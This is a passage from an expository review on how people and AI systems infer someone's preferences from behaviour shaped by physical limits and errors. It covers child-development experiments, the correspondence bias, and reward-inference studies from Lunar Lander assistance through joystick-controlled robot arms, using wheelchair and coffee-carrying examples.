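Some experiments test the inference an assistant needs more directly by asking children what someone likes. Even before children can answer such questions, they seem to notice whether a person had an alternative. Canteloup and Meunier describe an experiment by Gergely and colleagues in which 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light with her forehead. Later, 69% of the infants used their own foreheads if her hands had been free, compared with 21% if her hands had been occupied. The infants may have inferred that someone with free hands must have had a reason to use her head.

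How much a choice reveals also depends on the available options. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, preschoolers and 20-month-olds saw someone take five toys of one type from a container. The children inferred a preference when the selection was unlikely to be random. If only one in five toys in a large container were of that type, five random picks would all match about three times in 10,000. If every toy were of that type, the same picks would be no evidence of what the person liked.

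In *Young children infer preferences from a single action*, Pesowski, Denison and Friedman (2016) showed children stories in which someone took a worse toy instead of a better one. Three- and four-year-olds were more likely to think the person preferred the worse toy if she had taken it than if she had taken neither. From about age five, children were less likely to draw this conclusion when something had physically prevented her from taking the better toy.

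Their last experiment compared three kinds of constraint. Children aged five and six took into account physical barriers and whether the better toy belonged to someone else, but they had trouble seeing why the person's knowledge mattered. Adults took into account physical barriers and missing knowledge, but not ownership. The researchers concluded that people apply several specific ideas of constraint rather than one general idea.

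A young child might therefore conclude that the driver who thinks her chair tips over on left turns just likes turning right. The ownership result suggests a different problem, which is that people can disagree about what counts as a constraint. Someone can physically take another person's toy, but whether that toy is among her options depends partly on how seriously she takes ownership, which an assistant would also have to infer.

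### Reading beliefs into assigned essays

Adults do not always allow enough for constraints. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 Duke University students a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly written by another student for an exam. Some read that the writer had been free to choose a side, and others that the exam question had required a particular one. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (extremely anti-Castro) to 70 (extremely pro-Castro). The students' own attitudes averaged about 32.

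When writers chose which side to argue, readers rated those who wrote pro-Castro essays at 59.6 on average and those who wrote anti-Castro essays at 17.4, with higher ratings meaning more pro-Castro. When the exam question dictated the side, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9. Removing the choice halved the gap, from about 42 points to 21. Readers had noticed the constraint but still treated the essay as evidence of what the writer believed.

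Some of this may be reasonable. Suppose that one student in ten supports Castro, that every supporter will defend him when an exam demands it, and that only 60% of opponents will. A pro-Castro essay then raises the probability that its writer is a supporter from 10% to about 16%. How much the essay should change a reader's estimate therefore depends on how many people she thinks would comply. Jones and Harris concluded only that people "perhaps" give constraints less weight than a rational analysis would. They worried that some readers had missed the instructions or doubted the cover story, so they ran two more experiments, and readers still attributed the assigned position to the writer.

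Later researchers often found the same tendency. Gilbert and Malone, reviewing three decades of research, call it the correspondence bias. People conclude that someone was predisposed to act as they did, even when logic suggests people should not draw that conclusion.

Readers' estimates varied far more for the assigned pro-Castro essay than for any other. The variance was 148, compared with 18 for the next highest. Some readers seem to have judged the writer's attitude by the essay, and others to have discounted it almost entirely. In the later experiments, readers who saw a balanced essay by a writer who had been assigned a side inferred that the writer opposed that side. This inference is sensible, because doing less than the situation demands can reveal more about a person's attitude than complying does.

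### Limits that observers stop noticing

These experiments are fairly good evidence that people share assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. People generally assume that someone who keeps trying wants to succeed, and that a choice reveals little if there was no alternative. Versions of both ideas appear early in life. The evidence from animals is weaker, because most of it could be explained by the animals predicting food. An assumption can be widely shared and still be wrong, and the essay readers agreed that constraints mattered but not on how much.

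Repeated trying is an especially unreliable sign for people with lasting limits. The woman who never climbs her stairs may have tried for months and given up, so an observer who arrives later would see no attempts.

A constraint that never changes is also easy to overlook. *The Role of Alternatives in Children’s Reasoning about Constrained Choices* describes an experiment with 133 children aged 5 to 12. Some first watched people who could choose freely, while others saw only people whose second option was missing or hard to reach. Amemiya and colleagues report that children were more sensitive to constraints if they had first seen situations with more choice, whether the constraints ruled out an alternative or only made it less likely. A carer who has seen a woman only on the ground floor has no such contrast.

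Expectations about a group can have a similar effect. In *Stereotypes Decrease Children’s Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice*, most of 246 children aged 5 to 10 took a choice that fitted a stereotype, such as a girl playing with a doll, as a sign of what she liked, even when she had no other option. The experiment did not cover disability or old age, but someone who expects older people to prefer a quiet life downstairs could easily make the same mistake about the woman who cannot climb her stairs.

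## Learning a person's errors from tasks whose goal is known

A carer who doesn't know whether a woman dislikes the upstairs rooms or cannot reach them could ask her to fetch a book from the bedroom. The carer then knows her goal, so if she stops at the third stair, that is better evidence about her physical ability than about her preferences. Several research groups have used the same strategy in reward inference. They record someone doing practice tasks with a stated goal, learn how the person's actions fall short of it, and use that knowledge to interpret the person's actions when the goal is unstated. In the practice stage, they solve for the planner given the reward function, which is the reverse of ordinary reward inference.

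Suppose the two wheelchair drivers, who both turn right 90% of the time and left 10% of the time in free driving, are each asked by an instructor to turn left 20 times. Driver A succeeds all 20 times, and driver B succeeds four times, or 20% of the time. The chair can now estimate how often each driver tries to go left in free driving by dividing 10% by that driver's success rate. The estimate is 10% for A and 10% ÷ 0.2 = 50% for B.

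Twenty practice turns give only a rough estimate, however. Four successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%, so B might be trying to go left on as few as 23% of trips or on all of them. That range is high enough to distinguish her from A, whose range is 10% to 12%, but too wide to show whether she prefers one side. With 40 successes in 200 practice turns, her range would narrow to roughly 40% to 70%.

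Known goals also rule out the degenerate explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, at least during practice. A planner that ignored B's wants would not send her to different rooms when her destination changed, and a planner that reversed them would steer her away from whichever room she was trying to reach. But the theorem still applies to what she does after practice, unless the chair assumes that she keeps the same planner.

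The person also has to adopt the goal. If A disliked the left-hand corridor enough to ignore the instructor, the chair would record her refusals as failed left turns. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) gave a version of this problem in *Human irrationality* as a reason for simulating people instead of recruiting them. To pair real behaviour with real wants, an experimenter has to find out what people want, and any mistake about that carries over into the error model. Filan (2020) mentioned a partial solution from economics in an interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, which is to pay people in lottery tickets. Two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who wants the prize, because they double the chance of winning it. That works for a laboratory task, but it can't show how much a driver likes a corridor with windows.

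### Players who misjudged a game's physics

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried the strategy on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. They assumed that players act sensibly on a false internal model, like someone who skids on an icy road after braking as if it were dry. In their version of noisy rationality, players choose commands of higher value more often, and the value of a command depends on what the player expects it to do:

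value of a command = expected reward at the next step + γ × expected value of the situation it leads to

Both expectations come from the player's internal model, and γ is the discount factor. Most earlier methods solved for the rewards and assumed that this model matched the real physics. Reddy and his co-authors took the rewards from the rules of the game, with penalties for speed and tilt, and solved for the internal model. Because a recording doesn't show where the player expected the craft to go, the system looks for the physics under which the player's commands would have made the most sense.

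One task is not enough to learn the player's internal model. If she only ever aims at one landing site, a model in which every command leads straight to that site explains everything she does. The researchers therefore used nine sites. In a simulated maze with up to 49 targets, the recovered model became more accurate as the number of targets grew. In another simulation, the method recovered the user's false belief that the arrow keys set an object's speed, when they actually set its acceleration.

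Seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, governed the physics of Lunar Lander. The internal model that best explained the players' commands had a slower game speed than the real game. Players seemed to underestimate gravity, and they often crashed.

The system used the recovered model to convert each command into one with the intended effect. When a player fired a thruster, the system worked out where she expected the craft to be a moment later, then issued the command that would bring it closest to that position under the real physics. It did not need to know which site she was aiming for.

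Each participant played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first. Players landed successfully significantly more often with help and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The craft flew 30% more slowly on average, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which helped them keep it stable. They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

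| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 (not a significant change) |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The first two rows suggest that players saw a difference between the game obeying their commands and the game doing what they meant. The last row shows room for improvement, since even with help the average player disagreed that she had avoided crashing.

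The results don't show whether the players really had a false belief, because Reddy and colleagues had no independent measure of what the players believed. Someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts too slowly might also play as if the game were slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may also know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too demanding. The distinction may not matter much for converting commands, but explaining the controls could correct a false belief and would not speed up slow reactions.

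The study also did not show that a system can learn one person's particular errors. Some participants had to play with help before playing without it, so the researchers trained each player's assistance on the unassisted games of earlier players. They later fitted a model to each player's own games and found that it matched the model they had used to assist that player. The system had therefore corrected an error shared by 12 people with an average age of 24. Two wheelchair users with different impairments are much less likely to share an error, and each might need a separate calibration. Users of a breath-operated control might also need one each.

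A separate test, using only simulated users, inferred what users wanted from their mistaken behaviour. The users were wrong about what their buttons did, so the standard method learned the wrong rewards from their movements. Once the system had learned each user's internal model from tasks with known goals, it recovered accurate rewards on new tasks. A rival method that estimated the rewards and the internal model together did better than chance but much worse than learning the internal model first.

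### Learning the whole planner

A false belief about physics is only one kind of error. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a system could learn the planner without being told what kind of error to look for. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. If we assume noisy rationality, we can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

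They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One type of simulated person planned perfectly. The other five types either gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid them, looked only a few steps ahead, were too confident that their moves would succeed, or were not confident enough. Each type also had a noisy version, which made 12 in all.

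The method assumes that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. Shah told Filan that he could not define "the same" formally, because a single planner could contain a separate rule for every environment. In practice, the researchers used one neural network for all the grids and relied on the tendency of such networks to learn simple rules.

A stable planner is still not enough, because someone who always does the worst thing for the opposite goal is perfectly stable too. The researchers therefore added one of two further assumptions:

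- **Some rewards are known.** The system saw 7,000 grids with both the rewards and the person's behaviour, and trained the network to turn one into the other. It then froze the network and searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour on 1,000 new grids.
- **The person is near-optimal.** The system first trained the network to imitate simulated perfect planners. It then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the behaviour on 8,000 grids with no known rewards.

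The researchers scored each method by finding the best plan for the rewards it inferred, then measuring what share of the highest possible true reward that plan earned. A random guess at the rewards should earn about zero.

| Assumption about the planner | Average over all 12 | Perfect planner | Perfect planner with noise | Gives in to temptation, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 67% | 87% | 9% | 53% |
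| Noisily rational | 80% | 74% | 91% | 77% |
| Learned from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| Learned from a near-optimal start | 86% | 89% | 91% | 76% |
| Learned without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The last row is close to what one would expect from the theorem. Without the near-optimal start, the system found a planner and rewards that together reproduced the behaviour, but the rewards were almost useless for inferring what the person wanted. When the researchers moved the walls and tested how well each method predicted the perfect planner's next moves, this version was right 72% of the time, more often than any other, compared with 64% for the method with the near-optimal start. This illustrates Christiano's warning that predictive accuracy is the wrong standard for an error model.

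Shah told Filan that the version with known rewards was "unrealistic in practice" but that he had expected it to do much better than assuming near-optimality. It scored only about three points higher. One likely reason is that most of the simulated people were near-optimal. For the two noisy types that struggled with temptation, known rewards raised the score from about 76% to 99%. A person with a severe impairment may be further from optimal than any of these 12, so there is less reason to expect a system that starts by assuming near-optimality to work for her.

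Learning the planner also introduced errors, because a neural network only approximates planning. For the perfect planner, replacing the network with exact calculations raised the score from 87% to 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. But that conclusion depends on the exact calculations using roughly the right model. The same exact planner averaged only 72% over all 12 types and scored below 9% on two of the noisy ones, so an assistant that does not know how its user errs could still do better with the learned network.

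### Writing particular errors into the model

The alternative to learning the planner is to specify its errors in advance, as Evans and colleagues did for false beliefs and temptation in their simulated walkers. They modelled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + d) of its full value. A person who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. If both payments are 30 days further off, she prefers the $110, which counts as about $3.44, to the $100, which counts as about $3.23. When the 30 days are up, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

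They distinguished walkers who foresee such reversals from walkers who don't. A walker who heads for the vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way has probably failed to foresee the temptation. If so, the model can infer that she values the café more than the doughnuts, because she set off towards it, but not by enough to resist them as she passed the shop.

This approach uses a list of possible errors as its extra knowledge and needs no practice tasks. But the list has to include the error the person actually makes, and the researchers could check the model's answers only against other people's judgements. When 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once, 54% thought she preferred the café, close to the model's probability of 0.59. Evans and his co-authors said that finding a better standard than human judgement was a priority for later work.

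A model that leaves out one of a person's errors can lead to strange conclusions about what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who keeps forgetting her passwords. A system that doesn't model forgetting might infer that she enjoys resetting them. In their simulation, a woman named Alice had nine days to finish a tedious task and did it on the last day. After six days, a model that assumed she planned well apart from random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned that a high probability.

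### When a wrong error model is worse than none

Chan and colleagues measured how much such mistakes harm inference. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, and scored each inference by the probability it gave to the true reward function. When the system treated systematically irrational people as noisily rational, it could end up giving the true reward function a lower probability than before it saw any behaviour.

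For Driver B, for example, a chair that wrongly assumes both turns are equally easy soon assigns a probability close to 1 to her preferring the right, while a chair that has learned nothing still assigns a fair probability to her having no preference.

A system with the right model can learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one. In a simulated driving task, the system had to work out which of four weights a driver put on keeping up her speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two slower cars whatever the weight, so her behaviour revealed almost nothing about it, and the system typically left the probability of the true weight at about a quarter. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if she cared little about speed and swerved off the road to overtake if she cared a lot, so the system typically gave the true weight a probability of about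 a half.

A person's limits, correctly modelled, can reveal more about what she wants only if her behaviour still changes with what she wants. A driver who turns left despite a stiff joystick shows a stronger wish to go left than a driver with a light one. The woman who cannot climb her stairs stays downstairs whatever she wants, so even a correct model of her legs does not reveal whether she wants to go up. Chan and colleagues simulated flawed decisions, not physical limits.

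The model need not be exact. In many of the simulations, a model with the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This suggests that it may be more important for an assistant to know that a driver's left turns drift than to know exactly how often. Shah told Filan that noisy rationality is still a reasonable default for someone who knows little about a person's errors, though he accepted that it treats systematic mistakes as preferences.

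### From behaviour straight to wants

In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues dropped the explicit planner and trained a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using many tasks with recorded behaviour and known rewards. On the grids that Shah and his co-authors had used, this method came close to the maximum score for all 12 types of simulated person and matched or beat the version with known rewards on every one. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that it does better because it never has to approximate a planner and then work backwards through it.

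The behaviour does not have to be an attempt at the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations only reached towards the destination without picking anything up. A second arm trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for an arm trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrations made no progress. This result is promising for people who can point at a cup but not lift it, although programs produced all of the demonstrations.

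Schwarzer and colleagues also proved that, under certain technical conditions, the method approaches the best inference the behaviour allows as the training data grow. Systematic errors do little harm to the inference if each goal produces distinctive behaviour. For example, if an arm always reaches to the mirror image of its goal, the network can infer the goal perfectly once it has learned the pattern.

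When two goals produce the same behaviour, the best a network can infer is the average of the rewards paired with that behaviour in training. Suppose researchers assign "go upstairs" and "stay downstairs" equally often to people who cannot climb. Everyone stays downstairs, so the network learns that either goal is equally likely. This is better than concluding that everyone wants to stay downstairs, but the even odds come from how the researchers assigned the goals, so they aren't evidence of what any of these people want at home.

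The method also needs a lot of data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 100 demonstrations each. When the demonstrations circled a wrong position, cutting the tasks to 80 lowered the arm's progress from 93% to 81% on a simple reaching task, and from 78% to 50% on picking up and placing an object. Even 80 tasks with 100 demonstrations each would require 8,000 practice movements, a lot to ask of someone whose hands tire easily. The Lunar Lander players each supplied 45 unassisted games, but the system only had to estimate seven numbers about a known game.

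### Errors that change after practice

All of these calibration methods assume that people make errors in the same way after practice as during it. Reddy and colleagues considered this reasonable for people who have some experience with a machine but still find it hard to control. Shah and colleagues called their version of the assumption very strong, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues' proof requires behaviour in use to come from the same distribution as behaviour in training. None of the three groups tested what happens when a real person's errors change between training and use.

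Suppose the chair measured Driver B's success rate at going left as 20% in the morning, and by late afternoon tiredness has halved it. She still tries to go left half the time, but gets there on only 5% of trips. If the chair uses the morning's figure, it divides 5% by 0.2 and estimates that she tries to go left only a quarter of the time, so her fatigue looks like a preference for the right.

An improvement in her ability is easier to notice than a decline. If practice raises her success rate to 50%, she will go left on 25% of trips, which is more than her old success rate would produce even if she tried to go left every time. The chair could use this to detect that its calibration is out of date. A decline can't be detected this way, because less success and less desire to go left both reduce the number of left turns. Occasional trips to a destination she has named would reveal either change,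 but they would mean testing her repeatedly.

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, tried to model how a person's internal model changes. Their system uses recordings of people still getting used to a machine to learn a rule that predicts a person's next internal model from her initial one and everything she has since done and seen. In a study with a real robot arm, the researchers used such a rule to choose robot movements that would help people learn to control the arm, and found that this could make them better operators.

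However, Tian and colleagues can use the rule to describe changing beliefs about the machine, changing preferences or a changing goal, and the researcher has to choose which because the rule does not identify what has changed. If B starts turning left more often, the same mathematics could describe a driver who has learned to handle the joystick or one who has grown tired of the windows.

Help can also affect what people learn. The Lunar Lander assistance made the craft behave more as players wrongly expected, which removed some of the evidence that could have corrected them. Players felt they understood the physics better with help, but these were the physics of the assisted game. If players did learn the real physics, a system that kept converting their commands would start turning correct commands into wrong ones.

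A new task can bring out errors that the practice tasks never showed, and stating the goal can itself hide a limitation. A man with memory loss may walk to the dining room easily when someone has just asked him to. At noon he has to remember lunch for himself. If he forgets and stays in his chair, a system calibrated on walks he was asked to take would infer that he isn't hungry.

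## Teaching a robot to carry coffee with a joystick

Jonnavittula and Losey tried to avoid using practice tasks. Their robot receives a few demonstrations of a task but isn't given the goal. It separates clumsiness from intention using an assumption about what else the person could have done.

The main example is someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick and wants to teach it to carry a cup of coffee upright. An expert could coordinate the arm's joints well enough to keep the cup level, but this user's best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. The robot has to infer whether she meant to spill it.

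### The same spill under different assumptions

Suppose the robot initially considers two user goals equally likely. If the user wants the cup upright, her reward is minus the fraction of coffee spilled, so her attempt scores −0.75. If she wants to spill the coffee, her reward is that fraction, so the same attempt scores 0.75. Suppose also that she is noisily rational, with a beta of 5.

If the robot knows that she could only have spilled 75% or 100%, it compares just those two options. For someone who wants the cup upright, the options have weights exp(−3.75) = 0.0235 and exp(−5) = 0.0067, so she would spill 75% with probability 0.0235 ÷ (0.0235 + 0.0067), or about 0.78. Someone who wants to spill would usually empty the cup, and would stop at 75% with probability 0.22. The two goals started out equally likely, so the robot should now give "wants it upright" a probability of 0.78.

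If the robot assumes she could also have spilled 0%, 25% or 50%, it reaches the opposite conclusion. With those options, someone who wanted the cup upright would spill 75% only about once in 60 attempts, compared with about once in five for someone who wanted to spill.

| Spills the robot assumes were possible | Probability of a 75% spill if she wants the cup upright | Probability of a 75% spill if she wants to spill | Resulting probability that she wants it upright |
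|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or 100% | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 0.017 | 0.205 | 0.08 |
| Only 75% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Repeating the demonstration widens the disagreement. If she spills 75% three times, the robot with the correct choice set reaches 0.98, while the robot that assumes all five options are available drops below 0.001.

Assuming she is less reliable helps only a little. With a beta of 1, the robot that assumes she had all five options gives "upright" a probability of 0.38, and the probability stays below one half for any beta above zero. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating beta does more harm than underestimating it. A low beta is therefore a sensible precaution, but the robot still won't know that a level cup was never possible.

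### Which way to err

A robot's estimate of what its user can do will rarely be exact. Jonnavittula and Losey asked whether the robot should lean towards overestimating or underestimating the user's ability, and proved four propositions about the consequences.

The first three assume that the user is perfectly rational, so she always gives the best demonstration she can, and that the robot's assumed set includes this demonstration. They also assume that the robot's set contains either all of her real options or only real options. A demonstration then either rules out a reward function completely or leaves it possible. A reward function remains possible only if it scores no other option in the robot's set higher than what she did.

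**Overestimating the user's ability makes the robot overconfident, and underestimating it makes the robot too cautious.** Jonnavittula and Losey measure confidence by Shannon entropy, which is low when a few reward functions hold most of the probability. They compare each robot with one that knows the user's real choice set. A robot that assumes she has extra options rules out at least as many reward functions as this baseline, while one that leaves out some of her options rules out at most as many.

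**At worst, a robot that overestimates ability becomes certain of the wrong goal.** Suppose the user wants the cup upright but spills 75% of the coffee because she can do no better. The robot thinks she could have kept the cup level, which would have scored higher for that goal. So it gives "upright" a probability of zero and moves all the probability to another goal for which a 75% spill is the best choice. Bayesian inference can't raise a probability from zero, so no later demonstration can correct the mistake.

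**At worst, a robot that underestimates the user's ability learns nothing.** If the robot thinks her demonstration was the only motion she could make, that motion is the best option under every reward function, so the robot's probabilities for those functions don't change. She has wasted her effort, but the robot hasn't ruled out what she wants.

**Waiting for the user to reveal her limits takes too long.** A robot could treat the demonstrations it has seen as her whole choice set and expect the set to fill up. But she is trying to do the task well, so she seldom shows the bad options, which are the ones the robot needs for comparison. For this proposition, Jonnavittula and Losey assume noisy rationality and rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1. If the user has K options, the probability that she shows a given worst option at least once in N demonstrations is at most

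1 − [(K − 2 + exp(beta)) ÷ (K − 1 + exp(beta))]ᴺ

In their example she can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, so K is 2, and beta is 5. The chance that any one demonstration shows the cup turned over is then at most 1 ÷ (1 + 148.4), or 0.7%. The chance of seeing it at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%, and it takes more than 100 demonstrations to reach even odds.

The 29% depends on the rescaling, which puts the two options one point apart instead of the 0.25 in the earlier calculation. With the smaller gap, the user would empty the cup in 22% of her attempts, and 50 demonstrations would almost certainly include at least one emptied cup. Waiting is least effective with people who reliably avoid their worst option.

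Economists have a related result for noisily rational people. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, explain that researchers can estimate preferences correctly from a subset of the options a person had. Including options the person didn't have biases the estimate, and the bias is likely to be larger the more the person would have liked them. They simulated 1,000 people who each chose ten times among up to five products. Each person's true sensitivity to a product's features was 2. When half the people lacked one randomly chosen product and the researchers assumed that everyone had all five, the estimate was 0.72 too low on average. Removing the favourite product from 10% of people could lower the estimate by 0.74 if that product was much better than the next one. A level cup is this kind of option for the coffee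 user, because she would like it most but can't have it.

In the same simulations, Crawford and colleagues also tried sets containing only the products each person had already chosen. The average error stayed below 1%, even when half the people lacked an option. This method closely resembles the waiting that Jonnavittula and Losey rejected, but the simulated shoppers chose different products on different occasions. If a user spills 75% every time, the robot learns nothing because the set has only one member.

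### Generating clumsier attempts

Instead of waiting for worse demonstrations, Jonnavittula and Losey generate them. Their algorithm starts with the user's own demonstrations and adds altered versions of each:

- **Noisier versions** deform the path at random, as if she had made small slips.
- **Sparser versions** stay close to her path but use less joystick input. The algorithm looks for the inputs that minimise (distance from her path)² + λ × (total input)².
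- **More constant versions** also stay close to her path, but hold the joystick steadier. Here the algorithm minimises (distance from her path)² + λ × the sum of the squared changes from each input to the next.

The number λ sets how far a simpler version may depart from her path. Simpler versions count as possible choices because someone who managed the original could probably also have managed one that took less effort or attention. The robot then applies Bayesian reward inference with only these paths in the choice set. If the simpler versions spill more than she did, her 75% looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright. Once the robot has inferred that goal, it plans with its own abilities, so it can carry the cup level even though she never showed it how.

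The algorithm doesn't require practice tasks, but it depends on correct assumptions about what is easy for the user. For someone with a tremor, holding a joystick still may be harder than moving it. A path made with perfectly steady input would then be outside her choice set. If the algorithm included that path anyway, and it spilled less coffee than hers, the robot would again mistake inability for preference, though on a smaller scale. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that the method needs tuning and that the right settings may depend on the environment.

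### Simulated users and ten students

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the algorithm on four simulated users, each with a restriction. One could see only a short distance while steering around lava. Two others, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, could not change their commands quickly. The last had to guide three cars through an obstacle course while controlling only one at a time. The researchers wrote a short list of possible reward functions for each task, varied beta, and compared robots that made different assumptions about the user's ability.

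The robot that assumed users could do anything was overconfident compared with one that had access to their real choice sets. Robots that compared demonstrations with generated alternatives were more cautious, and the full algorithm used the simulated users' flawed demonstrations to recover what they wanted.

Ten Virginia Tech students, with an average age of 22, then used a two-axis joystick to control a real arm with seven joints. The researchers made each of three tasks impossible to demonstrate properly:

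| Task | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle | Students controlled the position of the robot's hand, but the arm also had to rotate to get round the obstacle |
| Stack a marker precisely | The researchers added random noise to the arm's movement |
| Carry coffee upright | Moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup |

Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task. The researchers trained three robots on the same demonstrations. One assumed the students could have done anything, another compared their demonstrations only with noisier versions, and the third used the full algorithm. The first learned to reproduce the flawed demonstrations. The full algorithm estimated the rewards more accurately than either alternative, and its behaviour came closer to what the students had been trying to show. Students also rated it significantly higher (p <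 0.01) on questions such as whether the robot had learned their objective and whether they would trust it.

The researchers set the tasks, so they knew what the students wanted, which makes the accuracy scores meaningful. But in every task, the student wanted to do better than the controls allowed. Nobody was trying to tip the coffee out or stop short of the bin, so a method that treated every shortfall as an inability would have done well. The study therefore could not measure how often the algorithm mistakes a deliberate choice for an inability.

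The restrictions also came from the equipment and were the same for everyone. Jonnavittula and Losey did not select participants for having a disability. The limits of a person with spasticity or fatigue may vary from one attempt to the next, and the altered demonstrations may not resemble anything she could do.

### When a smaller choice set misleads

The first proposition, that underestimating a user's ability can at worst keep the robot from learning anything, depends on the user being perfectly rational. Suppose the coffee user could have spilled 50%, 75% or 100%, and is noisily rational with a beta of 5. A 75% spill is the middle option, so it is equally likely under either goal and the robot should stay at even odds. A robot that underestimates her ability by leaving out the 50% option instead assigns "upright" a probability of 0.78, which is more confident than it should be.

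The robot can also infer the opposite of what the user wants. A user who could have done anything, and who wants to empty the cup, will still stop at 75% about one time in five. The robot with the two-option set would treat that attempt as evidence that she wanted the cup upright. Over many attempts she would usually spill everything, and a robot that kept the same two options would learn that she wants to empty the cup. But Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm builds its alternatives around whatever the user did, so the economists' result about subsets does not automatically apply to it.

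Freedman and colleagues studied these mistakes with fewer restrictions on how the two choice sets could differ. Their simulated people chose the best route they had across grids containing lava, and the robot inferred their rewards using a randomly chosen wrong set. Regret here means how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options, so a lucky mistake gives a negative number. The results depended on how the sets differed and on whether the person could have taken the best route in either set:

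| Robot's assumed set | Could the person take the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacks | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacks | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

Regret varied a lot around these averages. The median was zero for every kind of mistake, but the largest single regret in the last row was almost 25. Each row covers only 24 simulated cases.

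The coffee robot that assumes all five spills are possible belongs in the fourth row. It would belong in the fifth row if its designers also left out the 100% spill, perhaps because they thought nobody would turn the cup over. Her 75% spill would then be the worst result in the robot's set, and the probability of "upright" would fall from 0.08 to 0.02. Freedman and colleagues say regret is high in the last row because the robot's beliefs move directly away from the truth when the person's best effort is the worst option it considers.

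They advised designers to err towards a large set, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey recommend erring towards a small one. They also found that sets that were too small tended to make the robot overconfident. The two groups' advice suits different people. If the person could have taken the best route, adding options she lacked did no harm on average and sometimes helped. But a user who can't keep the cup level is in the bottom two rows if the robot's set includes a level cup. A small set containing only things she can do is safer for her, though it is hard to make sure that nothing else is included.

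Options can be missing even when the person could physically choose them. In another simulation by Freedman and colleagues, the person considered only routes that ended at a square called the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the end. The robot treated that square as one feature among several and wrongly assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava altogether. This error alone produced a regret of 0.67.

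### Mild preferences that look strong

Comparing people's attempts only with clumsier ones can also exaggerate how much they care about avoiding spills. Suppose a user can keep the cup fairly level but would rather have her coffee hot, so she drives the arm fast and spills some. If all the generated alternatives spill more and are no faster, the robot will treat her attempt as near the best she could do.

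Suppose the reward is minus w times the fraction spilled, where a larger w means that she cares more about spills. If the set contains only 75% and 100% spills and beta is 5, the probability of a 75% spill is 0.56 when w is 0.2, 0.78 when w is 1 and 0.98 when w is 3. Five 75% spills in a row are therefore about 16 times as likely if w is 3 as if w is 0.2. A larger w always fits slightly better, so only the prior or a fixed upper limit can stop the estimate from rising. If the estimate gets too high, the robot might carry her coffee very slowly and deliver it cold.

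One careful demonstration would help a lot, because the algorithm keeps every demonstration in the choice set. The robot would then have evidence that the user could do better and had often chosen not to. A user who can't do better can't provide that evidence. Her five identical spills look exactly like those of someone who could be careful but never bothered to show it, so the robot would need separate information about her skill to tell the two apart.

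### Later work on nearby actions

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) also uses generated alternatives, for robots that people can push and guide by hand. It trains the robot to score each demonstration above randomly altered versions of it. When a person corrects part of the robot's movement, the robot must also score the corrected part above what it was doing before. The method assumes that demonstrations are nearly the best possible, so it has the same difficulty with people who could have done better.

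In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) trained a robot to copy what people meant to do, without inferring a reward. Their method considers all actions within a chosen distance of each recorded action and trains the robot to choose one of them with high confidence. Because the robot's neural network tends to respond similarly to similar situations, this smooths out inconsistencies between demonstrations. Twenty students used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey, sometimes missing the puck. Robots trained on their play with the new method hit the puck more often than robots trained with three other copying methods (p < 0.001 for each).

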